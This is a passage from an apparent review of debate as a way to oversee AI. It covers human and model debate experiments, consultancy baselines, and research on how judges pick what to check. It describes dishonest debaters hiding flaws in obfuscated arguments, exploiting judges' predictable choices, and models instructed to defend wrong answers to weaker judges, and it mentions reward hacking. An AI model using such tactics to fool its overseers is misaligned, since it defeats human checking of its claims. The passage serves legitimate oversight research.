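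The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 questions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and deferred to each other on everything else. The debaters now chose what to check instead of the judge, mainly because the trials had to finish.

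Ought didn't report how often judges asked a useful question. No good method of questioning emerged from several months of play, but that doesn't show that people can't learn one.

### Free-text debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the OpenAI team's work in the second half of 2019. The team tried several kinds of question before settling on physics puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which needed careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) The debaters, who included contractors and team members, understood the physics, but the judges didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right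 answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

The first debates had almost no structure. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the result. Many workers rushed. The team then found more capable judges and let them question the debaters, a practice kept in later experiments, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

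Dishonest debaters avoided difficult questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or asking something else in return. Both sides often repeated their most persuasive argument instead of narrowing the debate to one disputed point. A dishonest debater who set the terms of the discussion could also mislead the judge using only true statements.

In the PSPACE theorem, the honest debater can force the debate onto the flaw. In the human trials, nothing forced the other debater to follow, so the judge had to work out which disagreement mattered. Barnes explained the difficulty in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. A judge who had to choose would "just be guessing every time", whereas the debaters know which line of questioning would expose a lie.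 Barnes didn't support this argument with a count of judges' choices.

### Debaters who chose the claim

The team therefore divided debates into rounds and let one small dispute decide the outcome. Both debaters built arguments and attacked each other's, so each combined Alice's role with Bob's. A round went as follows:

1. Both debaters wrote an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims. The argument and the statement it supported had to fit into 250 characters.
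2. Each debater raised objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater either conceded or challenged every objection to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remained, or the debate reached its depth limit, the judge decided who had won the last round. That debater won the whole debate.

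The debaters wrote at the same time so that neither could set the terms first. The researchers also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. The judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on, and a single proven lie could settle the debate.

At first, the rules didn't specify who chose the objection in step 4. To be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. If the honest debater won under this rule, they should also win under a more favourable one. The rule does little harm to an honest debater who knows the subject, because the two sides disagree about every available objection. As long as the honest debater attacks only false claims and challenges only bad objections, they are right on every branch. A debater who knows only that one of two claims is false is worse off, because if they object to both, their opponent can steer the debate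 to the true one.

Another option was for each debater to propose an objection, with one of the two chosen at random. This gave the honest debater some control, but the dishonest one could ask the same question again whenever its proposal was chosen. The debate might then never reach a claim the judge could understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had introduced *recursion payments*, which deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next claim. If only one debater was willing to accept the deduction, that debater chose. If both were, a random draw decided between them, and if neither was, the debate ended. Suppose each choice deducts 0.05 points and exposing a lie earns 1 point. An honest debater who knows of a flaw five levels down loses 0.25 points reaching it, for a net gain of 0.75. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing claims within a sound argument loses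 points each time and finds no flaw.

The scoring doesn't help an honest debater who can't locate the flaw. If each level offers two branches and the debater has to guess, five guesses reach the flaw in one of 32 debates on average. Guessing therefore earns about 0.03 points per debate, far less than the 0.25 points the debater gives up. The final OpenAI rule thus relied on the debaters' knowledge as heavily as the PSPACE theorem does.

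### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrowing a debate to one claim created a new problem, because a short claim taken out of its context can have several meanings. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over the edge. Displacement here is the volume of water that the iceberg pushes aside. The argument seems to work because "the iceberg" can mean two things:

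| The honest debater attacks | "The iceberg" then means | The dishonest debater's defence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that displacement increases | The ice alone | More of the ice is now under water |
| The step from displacement to spilling | The ice and the air together | If their total displacement rose, water would spill |

Neither meaning supports both parts of the argument, but this was hard to explain in 250 characters to a judge who was concentrating on the final round. The judge couldn't just penalise vague language, because honest debaters were often vague too.

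The team's solution was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the other debater. The copy dates from when the other debater made the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate later pursued. The honest debater can ask it whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it says that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step to spilling. If it includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If its answers contradict each other, the honest debater shows them to the judge. The rules limited questions and answers to 200 characters each and allowed about ten attempts at a question.

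In theory, cross-examination increases the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. The halving method for long computations fails when the machine's memory is too large for the judge to read, because Alice can describe the middle state vaguely and decide later what she meant. Questioning copies of her fixes every bit of that state in advance without anyone writing it out. But the honest debater must know what the copies will say, so the researchers imagined two copies of one model that can see each other's internal activity. The result also assumes unlimited computing power.

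Nobody can copy a human debater, so the trials used substitutes. One was backtracking, in which the debaters returned to the original statement if an answer surprised the questioner, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. The alternative was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. This encouraged debaters to leave clear notes, but an honest teammate could still misunderstand the debater.

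Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but gave no figures for how much it helped. The last step of prover-estimator debate still uses the idea.

### Arguments that the honest debater couldn't fault

The obfuscated-argument problem appeared while Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which should make its water squirt farther. Friction couldn't explain the conflict, because the principle also assumes that no energy is lost. Barnes was fairly sure that the dishonest side's argument was wrong, but couldn't find the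 mistake.

A judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it was simpler, but that would have meant weighing one whole argument against another, which the recursive rules were meant to avoid. The rules instead favoured the dishonest side, because an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

During 2020, the team deliberately built arguments of this kind. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build one for every physics question they were studying, and published examples about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every claim in the tree.

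Honest arguments were just as unwieldy. Two honest trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. At the bottom of the trees, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100 percent against 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

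Judges couldn't tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones by their length or by checking the final claim. Experts can sometimes notice that an argument is suspicious. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious of a mechanics argument if it avoided a simpler approach based on energy, but that she would have no such sense in quantum physics. The judges lacked this sense even in mechanics, because the team had picked people without it. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

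In the same interview, Barnes said that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them at will. The team did plan a stricter test. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for volunteers with "very good" skills in argument and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters. The judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. The December report contains no win rates from such a contest.

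Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if choosing branches at random would expose a flaw if it had one. Such an argument must be small enough to search, or so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' sampling protocol both rely on the second condition.

A reader of the December report suggested another solution, in which both debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote from each other's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved a theorem about their full-record protocol that applies when the arguments are short enough to write out in full.

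### Judging one step at a time

All of these protocols end with a person judging a small claim. In an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, Ought (2020) tested how well people do this by removing the selection step. Participants judged every step of an argument, but each judgment covered only one step. Ought called this *factored evaluation*.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Some participants estimated how likely a sub-claim was given the quotes, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all its sub-claims were true. The main claim passed only if every step passed, so the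 aggregator was AND.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Their arguments had 207 steps, which participants judged 1,552 times, an average of 7.5 judgments per step. Participants who saw only a main claim couldn't tell whether it was true, and got 20 out of 51 right in a forced choice.

People disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how the researchers combined their estimates. They took a chosen percentile of the estimates for each step and compared it with a pass mark:

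| Estimate used for each step | Pass mark | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, close to the lowest | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Ought's best reported setting used the 1st percentile with a pass mark of 23 percent, and gave 34 correct verdicts out of 49. Rejecting every claim would have given 25. The setting accepted one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose it after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new claims. They also couldn't show that breaking an argument into sub-claims worked better than presenting the quotes directly in support of the main claim.

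The best setting relied almost entirely on the most sceptical participant. Participants tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50 percent even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging would therefore have let more false claims through. Doubly-efficient debate treats the share of people who say yes as correct, so it does not protect against a bias that most people have.

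Combining steps with AND also made true claims hard to accept. If people pass a sound step 85 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only 52 percent of the time. That is close to the share of true claims accepted at the middle setting in the table. But mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims that the researchers examined at this setting.

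Saunders and colleagues also examined nine false claims that passed at the middle setting. In eight of them, participants had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert probably couldn't have exposed this gap even after noticing it, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote shows that something is missing.

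Li and colleagues' protocol assumes that people can easily tell whether a breakdown settles the claim. Ought's participants often couldn't, even with only a few sub-claims. OpenAI's later rules let a debater make the link between the sub-claims and the answer the subject of the next round, so the honest debater could explain what was missing.

The experiment was small, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims with short arguments in mind. The instructions changed slightly during the trial, and some participants judged several steps of the same argument. The experiment's error rates therefore don't show how reliable human judges are in general. For these arguments, though, participants passed nine false claims even after judging every step, so a debate that sent the same people only one step of each argument would also have passed all nine, no matter who chose the step.

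## Experiments with judges who question the debaters

Ought's participants judged steps that other people had laid out for them. From 2023, researchers also tested simpler debates in which the judge follows one continuous exchange and, in some versions, asks questions. A judge who asks questions decides, at least in part, what to examine, like the judge who followed a hunch in the example of eight sub-claims. The experiments mainly measured how often the judge's final answer was right, so they provide little evidence about how good such hunches are.

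### A story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were experts only in the sense that they had read a long story. The judge had to answer a question about the story but saw only the short excerpts that the debaters chose to quote. Experienced debaters, most of them from New York University's competitive debate team, took both roles.

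The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single consultant. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. The judge is like someone who consults one AI system and can't tell whether to trust it. Consultancy became the standard baseline for debate in later experiments.

*84% judge accuracy compared to consultancy's 74%*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after a consultancy. The debates were also shorter, at about two-thirds the length of the consultancies. When human debaters replaced less skilled AI ones, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. This would be expected if a skilled opponent helps the judge and a skilled consultant misleads the judge, although people and the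 AI systems of 2023 differed in more than skill.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. Every debate has one honest side, so 84 percent is how often the honest debater wins. The consultancy figure averages the judges' accuracy with honest consultants and their accuracy with dishonest ones, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent. Soundness depends only on accuracy with dishonest consultants, which the average doesn't determine. Judges would score 74 percent if they were right about 74 percent of each kind, but also if they believed 90 percent of honest consultants and rejected only 58 percent of dishonest ones.

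*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story has to think of a question that would bring that evidence out, and the consultant, who is the only one able to answer, has a reason not to. In a debate, the opponent also knows the story and can quote the damaging passage without being asked. The advantage of debate may therefore come largely from the judge not having to choose what to look for.

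When evidence stayed hidden, the error analysis doesn't show whether the judge asked about the wrong part of the story or asked the right question and accepted an evasive reply. The transcripts include the judges' questions, so someone could sort them by the passage each one concerned. But the experiment compared one adviser with two, and people with AI systems, without comparing the judges' questions with ones chosen at random or by a rule based on how the argument was built.

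Without such a comparison, a score of 84 percent could come from very different judges. One judge might always find the passage that settles the question but misread it 16 percent of the time. Another might find it in only 68 percent of debates, always read it correctly, and guess in the rest, which also gives 84 percent. If a dishonest debater learned where the second judge tends to look and kept the decisive passage out of those places, that judge would have to guess every time and would score 50 percent, while the first judge would still score 84 percent.

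Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judges in a 2024 experiment, but they used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. They tried 23 model configurations, some of which generated several arguments and submitted the one rated most persuasive. As in the 2023 experiment, judges did worse in consultancy than in debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that more persuasive debaters made Khan's judges more accurate, but they describe the results of debate experiments so far as mixed.

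In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge could ask clarifying questions after each round. Comparing this version with a fixed debate can show whether questions help, but not whether judges ask about the right things, since almost any question might draw out a useful quotation. Testing that would require a third version, which the experiment didn't include, where a random rule picks the claim that the debaters have to address next.

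### People and models judging the same debates

For an experiment published in October 2026 that gave the debaters no hidden text, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the technology wasn't viable.

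Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, writing at the same time for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants recruited online chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read the finished debate and answered again. Other participants judged a consultancy instead, questioning a single copy of the model for three rounds, so only they could influence what was discussed.

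In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde went into commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge allowed a single question could have asked whether Concorde carried paying passengers, but judges in the debate condition couldn't ask any.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
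|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 12.4% | 20.2% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but the improvement in the last row is not. In that row, the second question was about another fact about the same development, such as a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000, so the "before" and "after" figures come from different questions.

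The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. The debate group ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and coin flips would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but with groups this small, the final difference could easily be chance.

The judges' changes of mind are clearer evidence. Of the 23 judges who switched after a debate, 19 switched to the right answer. In consultancy 34 switched, 16 to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, which is roughly what would happen if judges tended to follow a consultant who was right half the time. After three rounds of asking their own questions, the consultancy judges were no more accurate, but their confidence had risen from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in any other condition with a single judge.

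The experiment doesn't show that people ask bad questions, because the consultancy judges had more freedom than the debate judges but no opposing debater to help them, and the effects of these two differences can't be separated. The reported results cover verdicts, confidence ratings and changes of mind, but not how often judges asked about each claim. No group had its questions chosen by a fixed or random rule.

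Carro and colleagues also balanced the sample so that about half the judges began with a correct general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. Judges who began with the wrong general belief were right 20 percent of the time before a debate and 44 percent after it, still worse than guessing. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no outside experts check them.

#### Voting and discussion

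Combining the votes of several human judges improved accuracy somewhat. The researchers grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In rooms where people talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while confidence rose by about five points.

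A vote among the three judges can correct one judge's misreading of the transcript, but it can't supply a fact that the debaters left out, because all three read the same transcript and couldn't ask for more. Judges who each questioned the debaters separately might uncover different facts, but the experiment didn't test this.

#### Model judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to language models that scored lower than the debater on standard benchmarks. These judges also answered before and after reading.

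| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. All the models except Gemma ended up much more accurate than the human judges, so the paper's title refers to how debate changed the models' answers, not how accurate they were. The facts were probably in the models' training data. Debate can do little to improve models that already answer most questions correctly, and it may lead them to abandon correct answers.

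To create more room for correction, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate and consultancy then had opposite effects on Claude Sonnet 4. After a debate, judges with the true belief rose from 91 to 93 percent, and those with the false belief fell from 13 to 8 percent. The same arguments seemed to strengthen whatever the judge had been told to believe. After a consultancy, judges with the true belief fell from 92 to 75 percent, and those with the false belief rose from 11 to 21 percent. They interpret this as deference to the only advocate present.

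Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructed beliefs improved from 50 to 60 percent after debates, and judges with the false belief gained the most. The instructions also told the judges to revise their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its belief may have been following the instruction to hold it over the instruction to revise it. These runs are therefore a poor guide to how a model treats beliefs it formed in training.

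Earlier research reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggests that debate usually helps when the debaters can read text hidden from the judge. When they have no such advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues similarly argue that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They use this to explain why model judges benefited from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments but mostly didn't in their own. They also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debater in ability nor too far below it. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close, and the small open models too weak to evaluate the arguments, but people gained from debate even though their gap was presumably the widest. Carro and colleagues call the idea about ability tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

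The debaters argued for assigned statements and weren't trained to exploit the judges, so the results describe average performance against ordinary arguments. Carro and colleagues cite an August 2026 paper as the first evidence that training models by debate reduces reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task well. But they say that keeping debaters from exploiting the judge is still an unsolved problem.

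### Challenging the weakest sub-claim

A judge's confidence can help decide which verdicts to rely on. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, accuracy after a debate was 61 percent overall and 75 percent among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more, who made up just over a quarter of the total. *Selective prediction* applies the same idea to a model's answers by reporting those that seem reliable and withholding the rest. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, let a second model decide which answers to report by questioning the first. The second model acts as the judge, and it chooses its own challenges:

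1. Alice answers a multiple-choice question and supports her answer with three to five sub-claims and a short paragraph of reasoning.
2. The judge reads everything and accepts, rejects, or challenges the "single most suspicious or least-justified sub-claim".
3. If challenged, Alice defends that sub-claim, and she may change her answer.
4. The judge reads her reply and decides again. If it reaches no verdict in 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

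An answer counts as reliable only if the judge accepts it and Alice never changed it. The selection rule in step 2 depends entirely on the judge's suspicion. The judge performs no reference checks, so the theorem about fallible reviewers doesn't apply to its verdicts.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports results on two sets of expert questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which non-experts find difficult even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers a wider range of academic subjects, and the simulations used 513 of its multiple-choice questions. "Accepted" in the table means accepted without a change of answer.

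| Questions | Alice | Judge | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
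| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 59.0% | 31.0% |

In the first two rows, the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones well. In the third row, nearly all the accepted answers are correct, but so are most of the others. Alice gave only eight wrong first answers there, too few to tell how well the judge detects them.

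On the harder questions, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25 percent of its right ones. Of the answers it accepted, 85 percent were wrong. The difference in accuracy between the accepted answers and the other answers is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that accepted answers were more likely to be right. The last pair of models did much better on the same questions, though that judge still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

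Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims, and may challenge only those it partly understands. That would be harmful if the judge chooses its own checks, because it would never question the sub-claims it understands least. A random rule would sometimes select those sub-claims, but Haiku might then ask about a false step in organic chemistry and accept whatever Alice replied. Better selection therefore wouldn't help unless Haiku also judged the answers better.

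The accuracy figures don't show whether a judge asked about the wrong sub-claim or asked about the right one and misjudged the reply. The protocol makes the judge name its target at every challenge, so the dialogues contain the information needed to tell these two errors apart. The published comparison uses only the verdicts and changes of answer, and Zhang and colleagues say that explaining the differences between models requires recording which challenges the judge selected. They didn't run the same questions with a judge whose targets were chosen at random.

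#### How often the judge asks anything

Even a careful analysis of what the judge challenges would have limited data. Sedoc and colleagues report roughly three model calls per question for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA. A run with no challenges takes two calls, one for Alice's argument and one for the judge to read it and give a verdict. Each challenge adds two more. An average of about three calls therefore means about one challenge for every two questions, so the judge challenged nothing in at least about half of the runs.

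Many verdicts thus rest on a single reading of the whole argument. The judge also had little need to choose what to check, because 12 turns allowed up to 11 challenges, enough to question each of the argument's sub-claims (at most five) twice. A judge that reads every sub-claim and seldom questions any of them has a much easier problem than the judge of a recursive debate, who can't go back after a bad choice.

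The two papers also give different figures for this pair of models. Sedoc and colleagues report 84.2 percent accuracy on the 77 percent of GPQA questions for which the judge accepted an answer, while the table's 93.5 percent applies to 108 of the 198 questions, or 55 percent. These figures can't describe the same set of acceptances, but they fit the usual pattern in selective prediction, where a stricter judge accepts fewer answers and a larger share of them are right.

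### Wrong answers defended on purpose

In the runs above, Alice tried to give the right answer. Soundness concerns an Alice who defends a claim she knows is false, so Zhang and colleagues ran two more tests on GPQA with Sonnet as Alice and Haiku as the judge. In both, they gave Alice the correct answer and instructed her to defend a wrong one. In the second, they also told her that the judge was a smaller model and instructed her to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku received its usual instructions and was not warned about the deception.

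Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1 percent) in the first test and 18 of 198 (9.1 percent) in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance. Four runs ended because the program couldn't read the format of Alice's replies. The researchers counted these runs as rejections, which hardly affects the rates.

Haiku accepted these deliberate lies less often than Sonnet's honest mistakes, of which it had accepted 7 of 47 (15 percent). The numbers are small, but a real difference wouldn't be surprising, because Sonnet makes honest mistakes on questions it finds hard, and Haiku probably finds them hard too. In the deception tests, Alice had to lie on every question, including the many that Haiku may have been able to answer by itself. A model that chose when to lie could lie only on the hard questions.

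Alice also had no chance to learn how Haiku picks its targets, because the models stayed fixed and each question was a separate run. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the results cover two particular strategies and don't estimate how often a false claim would pass against every possible one. Haiku's 91 percent success rate in the second test came against a liar who knew that the judge was weak but didn't know its specific weaknesses.

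The totals don't show whether Haiku asked about the false sub-claim in the 30 runs where it accepted a lie. This matters because Zhang and colleagues want to distinguish an answer that survived a real check from one that merely stayed the same through an exchange of plausible arguments. If Haiku never asked, a different rule for choosing what to check might have caught some of the lies. If it asked and Alice's reply persuaded it, a different rule would have made no difference.

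### A study with human reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also outline a study that would put people in the judge's place. It would record which challenges each reviewer selected, the evidence the model supplied, the checks the reviewer performed and the reason for stopping. The researchers would assign reviewers at random, within groups of similar expertise, to one of three conditions:

- a single check of the whole claim
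- a series of small checks on evidence that is all available from the start
- the same small checks on the same evidence, supplied only when the reviewer asks for it

All reviewers would have the same total time, including the time they spend choosing questions and finding evidence. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of splitting a review into parts, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of having to ask.

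The records would show where reviewers look, and whether they reject a true claim because evidence is missing or because they misread the evidence. But reviewers choose their own checks in both conditions that involve a series of checks. To find out whether their choices are better than chance, the study would need a fourth group that checks the same number of items on the same claims, using a list that a computer draws at random.

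## Experiments on how people choose what to inspect

Unlike the debate experiments, studies by auditors and psychologists have compared what people choose to examine with what a random draw or an ideal questioner would choose. Their findings bear on the theorems' three requirements for whoever picks the sub-claim: Alice must not be able to predict the choice, every place where she could hide a decisive lie must have a fair chance of inspection, and the checks must go to sub-claims that could change the conclusion.

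### Trying to be random

In one common experiment, people name digits from 0 to 9 as if drawing them from a hat and putting each one back. About a tenth of the digits should repeat the one before. *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* reviews research in which people strongly avoid such repeats, and do so consistently across participants and kinds of task.

A judge with the same habit would reach the flaw less often than one who draws at random in the tree of eight sub-claims joined by AND. Alice sees which position the judge picked at one level before she writes the sub-claims for the next, so she can put her next lie in the same position. A judge who never picks the same position twice in a row then has no chance of reaching the flaw. A judge who repeats a position half as often as chance would, or one time in 16, reaches it with probability 1/8 × 1/16 × 1/16,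 which is 1 in 2,048, compared with 1 in 512 for random draws.

People make a similar mistake with coin tosses. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, but *The role of the working memory storage component* cites experiments in which people considered sequences that switched 60 to 70 percent of the time more random. Suppose a judge has to follow one half of a computation at each of ten levels, and switches between the first and second half 65 percent of the time. At each level after the first, Alice puts the flaw in the half the judge picked at the previous level. The judge then finds it about once in 25,000 debates, whereas a judge who tossed a fair coin at each level would find it once in 1,024.

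These calculations use only the judge's previous choice, but an opponent could look further back. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* points out that a model based on the previous choice alone can't account for the longer patterns in people's sequences. Nobody can give a single figure for how predictable people are. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a basic consensus that people's choices follow predictable patterns, but they also find that the confusing variety of measures makes studies hard to compare.

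Some psychologists doubt that these patterns show a faulty idea of chance. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, tested the theory that people's expectations reflect the random sequences they experience, given their cognitive limits. If that's right, avoiding repeats may be a reasonable response to experience. Alice could still exploit the habit because it is regular.

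The experiments probably don't measure a judge's predictability directly. Participants were trying to be random, while a judge is trying to find a mistake, and sub-claims aren't interchangeable the way the digits 3 and 8 are. A judge's choices might be harder to predict because they depend on the content of the sub-claims, or easier because Alice writes that content. The experiments do show that a judge can't rely on their own sense of having chosen at random, so a judge who needs a random choice should use a die or a computer.

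### Samples that auditors pick by hand

Auditors can't check every transaction in a large company's accounts, so they check a sample. In *haphazard sampling*, they pick the items by hand, following no fixed technique but trying to avoid bias. The method is supposed to imitate a random draw, and researchers have tested whether it does.

Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001), in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*, asked 142 people to pick haphazard samples from two populations. The participants were final-year undergraduate accounting students, who chose from simulated inventory bins and vouchers (Journal of Accountancy, *Research Summary 22*, 2001). The size and location of the items influenced what they picked, although the guidelines tell auditors to ignore such features.

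Some experts had recommended making haphazard samples up to twice as large to compensate for bias. Hall and colleagues found that larger samples still over-represented the same items. The extra items made no statistically significant difference to the sample's composition in one population, and in the other they reduced the over-representation by a small but statistically significant amount.

A larger sample with the same bias can still catch more errors. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives realistic sample sizes. The FRC's reviewers entered the same high-risk case into the sample-size calculators of the audit firms they were examining. The accounts contained £31.5 million, and the threshold for planning the tests was a misstatement of £1.2 million. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items.

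Random draws would justify a number of this size. Suppose £1.2 million of the total is wrong, and each draw picks a pound at random and checks the item it belongs to. Then 78 draws have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The table compares random drawing with two imaginary auditors who pick by hand.

| How the auditor picks | Chance of finding an error with 78 draws | With 156 draws |
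|---|---|---|
| At random | 95% | 99.8% |
| By hand, reaching wrong pounds half as often as chance | 78% | 95% |
| By hand, never reaching wrong pounds | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the sample makes up for the bias in the second row, but it can't help the auditor in the third. Even with a larger sample, the second auditor still reports, on average, about half the true error rate. A judge in a debate mainly needs to catch lies, so extra checks can make up for a mild bias, as long as the judge sometimes checks each place that matters.

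Later research led by Hall studied samples that people picked from lists of accounting entries. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarizes three experiments that found several differences between haphazard and random samples. The researchers had expected people to save effort, to aim for a varied sample, and to respond to differences in how the entries looked. Aiming for variety resembles avoiding repeated digits. In a debate, Alice writes the list the judge picks from, and she decides how each sub-claim looks and how tiring it would be to check. She may therefore be able to influence a haphazard choice without knowing anything about the particular judge.

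The 2001 experiment used students and simulated records, and nobody had hidden errors where the students were unlikely to look. It measured whether the samples were representative, not how many frauds the students missed. Still, it showed directly that the students could not spread their attention as evenly as a random draw when asked to.

#### Picking some items on purpose

Auditors also choose some items because they look risky. All the firms that the FRC reviewed let their staff test *key items* first, such as very large transactions or ones that suggest fraud, and then sample from the rest. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' method of mixing a reviewer's own questions with random reference checks. If that sample is random, the remaining accounts still get some checking even when the key items are poorly chosen.

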